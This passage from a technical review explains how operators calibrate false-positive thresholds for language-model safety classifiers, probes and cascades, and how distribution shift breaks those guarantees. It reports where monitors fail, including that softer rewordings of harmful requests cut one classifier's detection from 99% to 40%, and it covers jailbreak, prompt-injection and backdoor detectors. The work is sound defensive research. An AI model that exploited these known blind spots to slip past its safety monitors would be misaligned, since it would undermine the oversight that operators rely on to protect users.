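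Larger models and more training data improved the scores in Jacob and colleagues' experiments. At an FPR of 0.1%, the 1-billion-parameter version caught 31% of attacks and the 8-billion version caught 65%. At the same FPR, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 examples raised the larger model's detection rate from 28% to 65%. At an FPR of 0.05%, its detection rate rose from 21% with 1,000 examples to 51% with 5,000, then fell to 48% with 20,000, even though the AUROC kept rising. Including ordinary chat messages in the harmless training data reduced false alarms on chats, but at the strictest threshold it lowered detection in application data from 71% to 54%.

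Carlini and colleagues improved detection by using a score closer to the likelihood ratio, which is optimal under the Neyman–Pearson lemma. They trained many models with and without a given example, fitted a normal distribution to the models' errors on it in each case, and scored the example by the ratio of the two densities. This accounts for examples that are easy for any model, whether or not it trained on them. At low FPRs, their attack detected ten times as many members as earlier attacks.

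Another approach is to train for the low-FPR region directly, by maximizing the partial AUC. The training objective then penalizes a harmful example only for scoring below the highest-scoring harmless ones. Gao tried this on the refusal monitor for FPRs up to 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the certified 10% threshold rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and the measured FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A version aimed at 5% reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%. Gao calls the experiment exploratory because the test results were already known when it was designed. Lower targets are likely to be harder still, because at an FPR of 1 in 1,000, only about one harmless example in a training batch with 1,000 of them affects the objective.

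### Leaving some items undecided

If the score is not good enough to keep both error rates low, an operator can leave some items undecided. The two-threshold method of Rava and Gang flags items above the upper threshold, clears those at or below the lower one and leaves the rest undecided. It limits two selective error rates, the share of decided harmless items that it flags and the share of decided harmful items that it clears. Both stay within their limits with probability at least 1 − δ.

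The operator needs labelled calibration examples of both classes and tries every pair of thresholds on them. For each pair and each class, the method counts e errors and k correct decisions and computes

B(e, k) = average of (r/α)^e × [(1 − r)/(1 − α)]^k over all r between 0 and α,

where α is the limit for that class. Each term compares how probable these counts are under an error rate r below the limit with how probable they are at the limit itself. B starts at 1, rises with every correct decision and falls with every error. A pair passes if B exceeds a critical value c in both classes.

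If decisions arrived one at a time with an error rate of exactly α, B would be a martingale, and the probability that it ever exceeded c would be at most 1/c. Rava and Gang calculate the probability exactly for the given sample size, which allows a lower c and so lets more pairs pass.

The same calculation covers all pairs of thresholds because every pair works inwards from the two ends of the score range, so the calibration items of a class can be arranged in one common sequence. Rava and Gang prove that if a pair's true error rate is above the limit, its B is never higher than the sequence's B after the same number of decisions. If the sequence's B never exceeds c, no such pair can pass, however many pairs the operator tries. The method then combines the lowest upper threshold and the highest lower threshold among the passing pairs, which leaves the fewest items undecided.

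The Neyman–Pearson formula for the minimum sample applies to each class, with δ replaced by 1 − √(1 − δ), which is about 2.5% when δ = 5%. Limiting false alarms to 1 in 1,000 then requires 3,675 harmless examples, and limiting them to 1 in 10,000 requires about 36,800. Limiting misses to 10% requires 35 harmful examples, and limiting them to 5% requires 72. If either class has too few examples, the method leaves everything undecided. Meeting both minimums is sure to be enough only when the scores perfectly separate the two classes in the calibration data.

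The table shows how many items stayed undecided in Rava and Gang's tests, with the same limit on both error rates and δ = 5%.

| Data | Limit on each error rate | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Normal scores, means 2 standard deviations apart | 10% | 42.2% |
| Normal scores, means 3 standard deviations apart | 10% | 1.7% |
| Recidivism | 20% | 95.8% |
| Recidivism | 25% | 64.0% |
| Recidivism | 30% | 35.5% |
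| Credit-card default | 15% | 87.6% |
| Credit-card default | 30% | 13.5% |

An ideal rule based on the true distributions would leave 19.4% undecided in the first row and none in the second, so some of the indecision comes from having only 500 calibration examples per class. On the recidivism data at 25%, two versions of *Learn then Test* left 74% and 79% undecided. In the simulations with normal scores, at most 0.5% of runs exceeded either limit, although 5% were allowed to, so the method is quite conservative.

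The 1.7% in the second row does not apply at the error rates that a safety classifier needs. If the separation is still 3 standard deviations, but the limits are 1 in 1,000 on false alarms and 10% on misses, the best thresholds are about 1.36 and 3.12. Even with the distributions known exactly, these leave 8.6% of harmless messages and 50% of harmful ones undecided. Of 100 harmful messages, the detector flags 45, clears 5 and leaves 50 undecided, so the 10% miss rate covers only the half that it decides. At 10 million messages a day, about 860,000 would be left undecided. That is far too many for human reviewers, so the operator would need a second automatic classifier for them.

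## How are thresholds set in deployed language-model safeguards?

Anthropic tuned the thresholds of its 2026 classifiers on public conversations, while Google DeepMind chose the threshold for its Gemini probes by minimizing a weighted sum of errors. Neither approach is a Neyman–Pearson or conformal rule, and neither developer gives a confidence interval for its false-positive rates.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that their classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. They then measured refusals on Anthropic's own traffic. Kramár and colleagues report rates on test prompts instead. The table also includes the 2025 system that Sharma and colleagues tested.

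| System | Rate | Measured on | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 system | 0.38 points | 5,000 conversations | Increase in refusals |
| Anthropic, separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | Live traffic | Flag rate |
| Anthropic, exchange classifier | 0.038% | Live traffic | Flag rate |
| Anthropic, two-stage cascade | 0.036% | Live traffic | Flag rate |
| Anthropic, cascade with a probe | 0.050% | Live traffic, one month | Flag rate |
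| Gemini probe | 0.7% | 33,132 short prompts | FPR on presumed harmless prompts |
| Gemini probe | 1.23% | 812 very long prompts | FPR on presumed harmless prompts |

An exchange classifier reads the model's response together with the user's prompt. The month of live traffic came from a shadow deployment, in which a system runs on real messages without acting on them.

If no more than 1 query in 100,000 is harmful, the newest Anthropic system's flag rate of 0.05% implies an FPR between 0.049% and 0.05%. Some of the estimates from smaller samples are less certain. The 0.38 points correspond to about 19 conversations, with an exact 95% interval of 0.23% to 0.59%. The 1.23% is 10 of 812 prompts, with an interval of 0.6% to 2.3%.

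The new design accounts for little of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, which has separate input and output classifiers, and set its thresholds on WildChat. This rebuilt version refused only 0.073% of live traffic. Most of the drop probably came from the thresholds, the training data or the switch from counting conversations to counting queries.

All four of their systems also flagged less than 0.1% of live traffic, the rate they had targeted on WildChat. Random error is unlikely to explain the gap. With 100,000 WildChat conversations, the flag rate of a threshold tuned to 0.1% would typically be off by about 10% of that target, but the live rates were 27% to 64% below it. For a service as large as Anthropic's, measuring the flag rate on live traffic matters more than a guarantee based on another service's users.

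### A weighted error instead of a target rate

Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimized

50 × FPR on ordinary prompts + 5 × miss rate on attacks

on their validation data. Raising the FPR by 1 percentage point is then worthwhile only if it cuts misses by more than 10 points. This is a cost-sensitive rule, which for an ideal score means flagging a message when its likelihood ratio exceeds 10. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, that cut-off is right for an operator who considers a miss about 10,000 times as costly as a false alarm.

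The weights determine the FPR only indirectly. For the normally distributed scores in the earlier examples, a cut-off of 10 gives an FPR of 1.2% if harmful scores have mean 3, 0.5% if they have mean 4 and 0.15% if they have mean 5. An operator who replaced the detector but kept the weights could therefore see the number of false alarms change several-fold.

An earlier version used a weight of 1 for misses instead of 5. The probe selected with that weight flagged 0.2% of ordinary prompts instead of 0.7%, but missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%. Kramár and colleagues raised the weight because they considered the miss rates too high. They also tried hard limits on the FPR, but found the resulting metric confusing because it was discontinuous.

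At 10 million messages a day, an FPR of 0.7% would produce 70,000 false alarms. That is too many for human reviewers, but a second classifier could check them.

### Cascades

A cascade runs a low-compute classifier on all traffic and a higher-compute one only on the messages that the first escalates. Escalating a harmless message uses some extra compute but does not affect the user, so the first stage can have a high FPR. In Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage cascade, the first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second. They set its threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks, and it escalates about 10% of traffic. The average compute per message is then 1/3 + 10% = 43% of what it would take to run the second classifier on everything. Their newest system uses a linear probe as its first stage, which needs almost no compute and escalates about 5.5%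 of traffic.

Let f₁ be the probability that the first stage escalates a harmless message, and f₂ the probability that the second stage would flag one if it scored all traffic. The system flags a message only if both stages do, so

system FPR = f₁ × P(second stage flags, given that the first escalated).

If f₁ = 10%, f₂ = 1 in 1,000, and the two stages err independently, the system FPR is f₁ × f₂, or 1 in 10,000. If the first stage instead escalates every harmless message that the second would flag, the system FPR is f₂, or 1 in 1,000. Real cascades probably fall in between, because the two classifiers tend to flag the same messages.

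Cunningham and colleagues calibrated the second stage of their two-stage cascade by itself, to flag 0.1% of WildChat. This keeps the whole system's flag rate on WildChat at or below 0.1%, but the actual rate may be far below that limit. If the two stages' errors were independent, the second stage could have an FPR of 1% and the system would still meet a 0.1% target. If the second stage's scores on harmful inputs had mean 4, this change would raise its detection rate from 82% to 95%.

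Calibrating the pipeline as a whole avoids this waste. The operator fixes the first threshold in advance, then assigns each harmless calibration message its second-stage score if the first stage escalates it and minus infinity otherwise. The pipeline flags a message exactly when this combined score exceeds the second threshold, so it is an ordinary detector and the Neyman–Pearson and conformal rules apply without change. The sample size n includes the messages that the first stage did not escalate. With 29,956 harmless messages, the minimum for a target false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 with δ = 5%, the second-stage classifier would have to score only about 3,000.

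The same approach works when the final score combines both stages. In Anthropic's newest system, the final score of an escalated message is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In experiments comparing such combinations, Cunningham and colleagues calibrated each complete system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

Calibrating each stage separately is riskier when any stage can block a message by itself, as the input and output classifiers can in Sharma and colleagues' system. Two such filters, each with an FPR of 0.1%, have a joint FPR between 0.1% and 0.2%, and ten could reach 1%.

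Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade that combines both arrangements. The probe clears messages with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends the rest to a prompted Gemini model, which answers yes or no. Hence

system FPR = P(probe flags) + P(probe defers and Gemini flags),

where both probabilities are for harmless messages. Gemini cannot correct the probe's direct flags, so the upper threshold must have an FPR below the target for the whole system. The prompted model has no threshold to adjust, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts when used alone. The cascade had its lowest weighted error when the probe deferred about 8% of prompts to Flash, although the confidence intervals for most settings overlapped.

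### Repeated scoring

Many safeguards score a conversation again after each message, or even after each token (a word or part of a word). Sharma and colleagues' output classifier stops the response at the first token whose score exceeds the threshold. Each check is another chance of a false alarm. With 50 independent checks, each with an FPR of 1 in 1,000, the chance of flagging a harmless conversation is

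1 − (1 − 0.001)^50 ≈ 4.9%,

or 49 times the rate for one check. As with many messages from one user, the true figure depends on how false alarms cluster, and it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%.

Calibrating on each conversation's highest score solves the problem. The detector flags at least one message in a conversation exactly when the conversation's highest score exceeds the threshold. If the calibration conversations are exchangeable with future harmless ones, so are their highest scores, however strongly the scores within each conversation depend on one another. The conformal and Neyman–Pearson rules then work as before, except that n is the number of conversations instead of messages.

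A threshold set this way is higher than one calibrated on single messages, so it catches fewer harmful messages. For 50 independent, normally distributed scores, the threshold rises from 3.09 to 4.11, and the chance of catching a harmful message whose score has mean 4 falls from 82% to 46%. If a conversation contained five such messages with independent scores, the detector would still catch at least one of them 95% of the time.

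The calibration conversations also need realistic lengths. At the threshold of 4.11, a harmless conversation with 10 checks has a 0.02% chance of being flagged, while one with 500 checks has a 1% chance. The average false-positive rate can therefore meet the target even though users with long conversations get most of the false alarms. Logs from a service that already stops suspicious conversations contain no scores after the stop, so the recorded maximum may be too low.

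Kramár and colleagues found that prompt length can matter a lot. They tuned their thresholds on short prompts, then tested several probes on harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines token scores | FPR, short prompts | FPR, long prompts | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Highest token score in each of 20 components, added up | 1.12% | 82% | 0% |
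| Highest average over 10 neighbouring tokens (selected probe) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3% |

Averaging over the whole prompt dilutes a short harmful passage until the probe no longer detects it. Taking the highest scores gives a long harmless prompt hundreds of thousands of chances to exceed the threshold. The selected probe takes weighted averages over small windows, so one unusual token has less influence. Cunningham and colleagues smooth their probe's scores over neighbouring tokens for the same reason.

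### Single thresholds and sequential tests

A fixed threshold on each score ignores evidence that builds up gradually, such as ten mildly suspicious messages in a row, but sequential tests can use it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of calibrating a single threshold with two versions of a sequential test called the e-valuator. In each case, a safe sequence counts as one false alarm if it is flagged at any step.

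| Monitor | What it compares with a threshold | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | Each score | FPR at most α on average over calibration sets |
| Upper confidence bound | Each score | FPR at most α with probability at least 1 − δ |
| E-valuator, anytime version | Evidence from all scores so far | FPR at most α for any sequence length, if the evidence ratio is exact |
| E-valuator, calibrated version | Evidence from all scores so far | FPR at most α with probability at least 1 − δ |

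After each step t, the e-valuator computes

M(t) = P(scores so far, given an unsafe sequence) / P(scores so far, given a safe sequence).

In a safe sequence, this ratio is a martingale that starts at 1, so its average remains 1 at every step. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm and stops as soon as M(t) reaches 1/α. The average value at the stopping point is at most 1, and the value is at least 1/α whenever there is an alarm, so at most a fraction α of safe sequences can ever trigger one. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds for sequences of any length.

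In practice, the e-valuator has to estimate the ratio, so it trains a separate classifier for each step. Errors in those estimates can break the anytime guarantee. The calibrated version has a guarantee that does not require accurate ratios, because it sets its threshold from the highest ratio in each held-out safe sequence, just as one would calibrate on each conversation's highest score.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitors on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, counting incorrect answers as unsafe, and on two collections of harmful interactions with language models. The anytime e-valuator exceeded its 5% and 10% targets on solutions by Mistral-7B, a small open model. The other monitors stayed within their limits.

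No method detected the largest share of unsafe sequences in every test. The calibrated e-valuator and the upper confidence bound did about equally well on mathematics. The e-valuator did best on multi-turn conversations, and the single thresholds did best on the other harmful interactions. The single thresholds consistently raised correct alarms earlier, which leaves less unsafe output for the user to see. On mathematics, their correct alarms came about halfway through the solution on average.

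The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of monitor. With a target of 30%, monitors caught over 90% of Mistral's incorrect solutions when they used a separate model to score the solutions, but only about half when they used Mistral's own confidence in its words.

The lowest target in these experiments was 5%, far above the rates that a busy service needs. At 1 in 1,000, the anytime e-valuator would raise an alarm only when the estimated ratio reached 1,000, and such extreme ratios are hard to estimate accurately. The other three methods would need more safe sequences, but their guarantees would still hold. A single threshold on each conversation's highest score is therefore a sensible default. The calibrated e-valuator is worth trying where harm tends to emerge over several messages.

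### Counting referrals and denials

A safeguard that can allow a message, deny it or refer it to a reviewer has more than one possible FPR. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own defence for AI applications that use external tools in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. They ran it on 3,479 malicious and 1,521 harmless texts, first without and then with a language model that reviews some of the doubtful cases.

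| Measure | Without model review | With model review |
|---|---|---|
| FPR, counting referrals and denials | 11.70% | 11.70% |
| FPR, counting denials only | 1.51% | 4.73% |
| Detection rate, counting referrals and denials | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Detection rate, counting denials only | 0.8% | 42.3% |

The 11.70% figure has a 95% interval of 10.2% to 13.4%, or 9.6% to 13.9% after allowing for texts derived from one another. Without the model, the system denied only 51 texts and referred 3,424 to a person. The detection rate of 94.8% and the FPR of 1.51% use different conventions, so quoting them together would make the system look far better than it is.

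The model turned 1,492 referrals into denials, 49 of them for harmless texts. This tripled the number of harmless texts that the system denied, but a combined count of referrals and denials does not show the change.

An operator who refers messages to people needs one target rate for referrals, based on the review budget, and a stricter one for denials. Without the model, the system referred 155 harmless texts, or 10.2%. At that rate, the service with 10 million messages a day would send reviewers about a million harmless messages daily. Anthropic's newest cascade escalates 5.5% of traffic but refuses only 0.05%. Leaving escalations out of its FPR is reasonable because a classifier handles them rather than a person.

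Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also traced the source of each error. The system's rule-based stage flagged 801 of the harmless texts, or 52.7%. Later stages cleared 750 of those and flagged another 127, which left 178 harmless texts flagged. That total could not have been calculated from the rule stage's FPR alone. The system denied 23 harmless texts without using the model, all because of a filter designed to find leaked passwords in responses. The pipeline had applied the filter to the start of the user's input, where it blocked a question about resetting a forgotten password.

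The threshold for denying a text also changed during the run. A calibration component used different settings while it warmed up, so the score rule denied 24 of the first 48 texts and none of the remaining 4,952. Twelve of the denied texts appeared again later, and the system referred them instead. An FPR measured during the warm-up would not apply afterwards, so an operator should calibrate and test the system in the state it will be in for live traffic.

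## What does distribution shift do to the guarantee?

A distribution shift breaks the false-positive rate guarantee only if it changes the distribution of scores for harmless messages. Other differences between calibration data and live traffic don't change the false-positive rate, although they can affect how useful the detector is.

If attacks become more common but look the same as before, only precision changes. On the service with 10 million messages a day and an FPR of 1 in 10,000, ten times as many attacks would raise precision from 7% to 44%, but the detector would still raise about 1,000 false alarms a day.

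If attackers change their methods, the detection rate changes, and precision changes with it. Karne rewrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness without changing what they asked for, then classified every version at the same threshold. Qwen3Guard, an open safety classifier, flagged 99% of the bluntest versions but only 40% of the most indirect ones. Its FPR was the same throughout, because the harmless messages had not changed.

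The FPR guarantee can fail when harmless traffic changes, for example because a service launches in a new country or adds a tool for programmers. Updating the monitored model can also break the guarantee, even if the traffic stays the same, because a probe reads that model's activations and the update may alter every score. Even a complete change of subject doesn't affect the FPR if the new harmless messages have the same distribution of scores as the old ones.

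### How small shifts grow in the tail

Suppose a detector has an FPR of 1 in 10,000 when a group of pharmacists starts to use the service. They send 1% of the harmless traffic, and the detector flags 5% of their messages. The overall FPR becomes

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0006,

or 6 in 10,000. False alarms rise from about 1,000 a day to about 6,000, and some 5,000 of those are on the pharmacists' messages.

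A slight change in everyone's messages can have a similar effect. Suppose harmless scores follow a standard normal distribution and then all rise by half a standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33, set for an FPR of 1 in 100, is now only 1.83 standard deviations above the mean, and 3.4% of harmless messages exceed it. The same shift raises the FPR about eightfold at a threshold set for 1 in 100,000.

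The table shows how many times its target the FPR reaches in each example. We assume that the pharmacists' scores are also normal, with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 2.07, which gives the 5% flag rate at the threshold for a target FPR of 1 in 10,000.

| Target α | New group, 1% of harmless traffic | All harmless scores half a standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
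| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 8.3 |

An operator might not notice the pharmacists at a target false-positive rate of 1 in 100, but at 1 in 100,000 they would cause more than 90% of the false alarms.

The FPR can rise even when the average score doesn't change. If harmless scores are normally distributed and their standard deviation grows by 10% but their mean stays at zero, the FPR rises 1.7-fold at a target of 1 in 100 and 5.3-fold at 1 in 100,000. How quickly this factor grows as the target falls depends on the shape of the tail. With an exponential tail, adding the same amount to every score multiplies the FPR by the same factor at every target.

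Scores can also fall. The guarantee then still holds, but the threshold is stricter than it needs to be.

### Two bounds on the damage

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. A score above the threshold is such an event. If the old and new harmless distributions differ by at most ε, then

FPR ≤ α + ε.

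Bista and colleagues state this bound for their phishing filter. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves a more general version and stresses that the relevant distance is between the scores, not the raw data, which can differ much more.

The bound can be informative for error rates of 5% or 10%, but with α = 1 in 100,000 and ε = 1 in 1,000, it allows an FPR of 101 in 100,000. A service that planned for 100 false alarms a day could then get 10,100. The bound is also far above the true rate in both examples. The pharmacists change the distribution by up to 1%, which gives a bound of 1.01% when the true rate is 0.06%. A rise of half a standard deviation corresponds to ε ≈ 0.20, so the bound is about 20% even where the true rate is 8 in 100,000.

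It is also impractical to show that ε is small enough. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that the total variation distance is impractical to estimate without knowing the two densities. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces it with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distribution curves. An operator can estimate this distance from samples of scores, and it is often much smaller, so the bound is generally tighter. But by the DKW inequality, estimating even one of the curves to within 1 in 100,000 would take about 18 billion messages, while about 300,000 harmless messages without a false alarm would be enough to check the FPR directly.

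A bound that multiplies the target works better at low rates. Let p(s) be the density of harmless scores at calibration and q(s) their density in live traffic. If q(s) is at most B × p(s) for every score s, then for any threshold t

new FPR = ∫ q(s) ds over s > t ≤ B × ∫ p(s) ds over s > t = B × old FPR.

If the old FPR was at most α, the new one is at most Bα. With B = 2, the limit doubles whatever the target, so 1 in 100,000 becomes 2 in 100,000. Both bounds hold at any fixed threshold, so they apply to both the marginal and the calibration-conditional guarantees.

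An operator can sometimes work out B without estimating a density. Suppose harmless traffic consists of known groups, and only their shares change, while the distribution of scores within each group stays the same. Then B is at most the largest ratio of a group's new share to its old one. If security researchers grow from 2% to 6% of harmless traffic and no other group's share more than triples, the FPR can at most triple.

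The same argument fails for a group that was missing from the calibration data, such as the pharmacists, because its old share was zero. It also fails when everyone's scores rise. For normal scores that rise by half a standard deviation, the ratio q(s)/p(s) is e^(s/2 − 1/8), which has no upper limit. Only the ratios above the threshold matter for the FPR, but the calibration set has few or no scores there from which to estimate them.

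### What happens when thresholds move to new data

Two collections of ordinary chatbot messages can differ enough to double or triple the FPR. Karne set seven monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from WildChat, then applied the same thresholds to LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, filtered the same way. The monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of the second collection. Each threshold was based on about 100 flagged messages, so sampling error would explain a relative difference of perhaps 10% or 20%, which is too small to account for the increase.

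The two collections differ. English makes up 46% of the WildChat messages and 79% of the LMSYS ones, and 28% of the LMSYS messages contain markers where someone removed personal details. The filters may also have left more harmful messages in one collection than in the other, which would exaggerate the difference in FPR.

Keeping the false-positive rate at 1% on LMSYS required thresholds that flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat and caught fewer harmful requests. Karne tested the thresholds on 344 harmful requests that the protected model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. Qwen3Guard missed 245 of them at the WildChat threshold and 330 at the LMSYS threshold.

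Thresholds set on curated prompts transferred worse. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) on four language models each. They set every threshold for an FPR of 5% on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat, the MTK detector's FPR ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across the four models. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 detector-model pairs had an FPR above 5%.

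With so few calibration prompts, chance alone could have produced rates of up to about 9%, but most combinations had higher rates. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, its FPR was lower, so calibration set size does not explain the gap. A more likely cause for MTK and one of the other detectors is that both had already used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' messages, which made the thresholds too low.

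Bista and colleagues saw smaller and less regular effects when they calibrated on legitimate emails from one public source and tested on another, with a target FPR of 1%. Their fine-tuned filter had an FPR of 2.1% when calibrated on Enron emails and tested on 801 SpamAssassin emails, compared with 1.1% when both sets came from SpamAssassin. The 2.1% represents only 17 false positives, with an exact 95% interval of 1.2% to 3.4%, so the filter probably exceeded its target, but by an uncertain amount.

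In the opposite direction, GPT-4o's FPR was 1.7% on 3,110 Enron emails, compared with 0.1% when it was calibrated on Enron. With only ten distinct scores, a small change in the calibration data can move the threshold past a group of tied emails. Claude stayed below 1% in both directions, so a change of source does not always raise the FPR above its target.

Specialist questions can raise the false-positive rate (FPR) far more. The thresholds in *Constitutional Classifiers* had to meet several limits, including an increase in refusals of at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations. On harmless chemistry questions, the filters' FPR was 1.50% for MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and 26.05% for GPQA, a much harder set of graduate-level science questions.

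No service's ordinary traffic looks like GPQA, but if such questions made up 1% of harmless traffic, they would add about 0.26 points to the overall FPR. Sharma and colleagues measured 0.38 points on real conversations. In their tests, larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness to attack, so the errors come partly from the scores and not just from the threshold.

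In other cases the scores still separate harmful inputs from harmless ones, and only the threshold is wrong. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a language model misbehave. The detector measures how often the model accepts the next words that a helper model proposes, and flags inputs with a low acceptance rate. The average rate on harmless inputs was about 0.83 for school mathematics but 0.68 for news summaries, which leave more room for different wordings. A threshold suited to mathematics could therefore flag many harmless summaries. The detector's AUROC was still between 0.965 and 1.000 on the three kinds of input for which the paper reports it, because inputs with a trigger scored far below harmless ones in every domain.

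The size of the error is hard to predict. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) studies detectors for models that process both images and text. Transferred thresholds exceeded a 5% FPR target in 9 of 16 configurations for one model and 11 of 16 for another, with worst FPRs of 79% and 67%.

Conformal calibration does not prevent such failures. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to judge from a language model's activations whether its answer was correct, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the probe accepts. They trained and calibrated the probes on six kinds of question, such as biology and arithmetic, and tested them on a seventh, with a target false-positive rate of 30%.

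| Threshold | Mean FPR | FPR exceeded in a fifth of tests | Mean share of correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal, designed for multiple tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The ordinary conformal threshold met its target on average, but in a fifth of the tests the FPR was above 47%. The multi-task version was safer, but it accepted fewer than half as many correct answers. Azizian and colleagues explain that the direction in activation space that separates right answers from wrong ones differs between tasks, so the scores transfer badly in this case.

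These experiments used limits from 0.5% to 30%. None tested a target of 1 in 10,000 or below, and the test sets would have been too small to do so.

Karne's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect at lower FPRs. If scores are normally distributed and those on LMSYS are 0.27 to 0.53 standard deviations higher, thresholds that flag 1% of WildChat will flag 2.0% to 3.6% of LMSYS. Under the same assumption, thresholds that flag 1% of LMSYS will flag about 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat, which matches the second set of results. For a target FPR of 1 in 100,000, thresholds set on WildChat would produce an FPR on LMSYS three to nine times the target. But the assumption's fit to results between 0.2% and 4% is weak evidence that it holds at a rate hundreds of times lower.

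### Why one group can bear most of the false alarms

Even without any shift, a detector can meet its FPR target on overall traffic and still have a very high FPR for some users. Because the overall rate is an average, a group that sends a share w of harmless traffic can have an FPR of up to α/w without the overall rate exceeding α. At a target of 1 in 10,000, the detector could flag 1% of the harmless messages from a group that sends 1% of harmless traffic, or every harmless message from a group that sends 0.01%.

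Low targets make this concentration more likely, because the threshold is so high that only the highest-scoring groups reach it. Suppose the operator in the earlier example recalibrates on a large new sample in which the pharmacists have their proper share of 1%. The threshold rises from 3.72 to 4.42, and the overall FPR returns to 1 in 10,000. But the pharmacists still receive about 95% of the false alarms, because the detector flags about 1 in 105 of their harmless messages and 1 in 200,000 of everyone else's. At a target of 1 in 100, they would receive only about a third of the false alarms.

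A pharmacist who sends 1,000 messages can expect nine or ten false alarms, while 200 other users who send 1,000 messages each can expect about one in total. The higher threshold also lowers the detection rate for everyone, from 61% to 34% if harmful scores have mean 4.

Real filters show smaller differences of the same kind. Sharma and colleagues tested their filters on 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry and found that they blocked 3.4% beyond those the model itself refused. That is roughly nine times the 0.38-point increase on ordinary conversations, although the two samples came from different services. Bista and colleagues state explicitly that their method does not guarantee fairness between groups.

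When one group causes most of the false alarms, the overall FPR also depends heavily on that group's size. If the pharmacists' share of harmless traffic doubles from 1% to 2%, the overall FPR rises from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 2 in 10,000, which is close to the maximum the density-ratio bound allows for B = 2.

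## Can control be restored after a shift?

The most dependable remedy is to collect new harmless messages and reset the threshold by the same rules. At 10 million messages a day, the 299,572 examples that the Neyman–Pearson method needs for a target of 1 in 100,000 arrive in under an hour. Operators who cannot get that many new messages, or whose traffic keeps changing, can use other remedies that rely on old data, a few new examples or reviewers' verdicts. Most of these work much less well at 1 in 100,000 than at the 5% or 10% where researchers have tested them.

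### Weighting old examples

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, keep the old calibration set but count some examples more than others. Let w(x) be the density of message x in the new harmless traffic divided by its density in the old. A kind of message that has become twice as common gets a weight of 2. The p-value of a new message x is then

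p(x) = [w(x) + total weight of calibration examples scoring at least s(x)] / [w(x) + total weight of all calibration examples],

and the operator flags x if p(x) ≤ α. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. With correct weights, the FPR on the new traffic is at most α on average over calibration sets. The weights need to be right only up to a common factor, but every kind of harmless message in the new traffic must also have occurred in the old. No weighting can help with a group that was absent from the old traffic, such as the pharmacists in the previous section.

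Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aircraft-wing noise, with a target error rate of 10%. An artificial shift raised the error rate of ordinary conformal prediction from 9.8% to 17.8%, and weighting brought it back to 9.2%. Results varied more from one calibration set to the next than they did without a shift, because a few heavily weighted examples dominate the calculation. A common measure of this loss is

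effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw².

Ordinary conformal prediction with that many unshifted examples showed almost exactly the same spread.

At very low target rates, however, the effective sample size can look adequate even when almost no calibration scores are left in the tail. The table covers a case where harmless scores follow a standard normal distribution, then all rise by half a standard deviation, and the operator knows the weights exactly.

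| Target α | Old examples | Effective sample size | Expected old scores above the correct threshold, before the shift | Same, after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 779 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 7,788 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 77,880 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 778,800 | 10 | 0.9 |

In the last row, the effective sample size is 78% of the original, but the operator can expect fewer than one old score above the correct threshold, compared with ten in a fresh set of a million messages.

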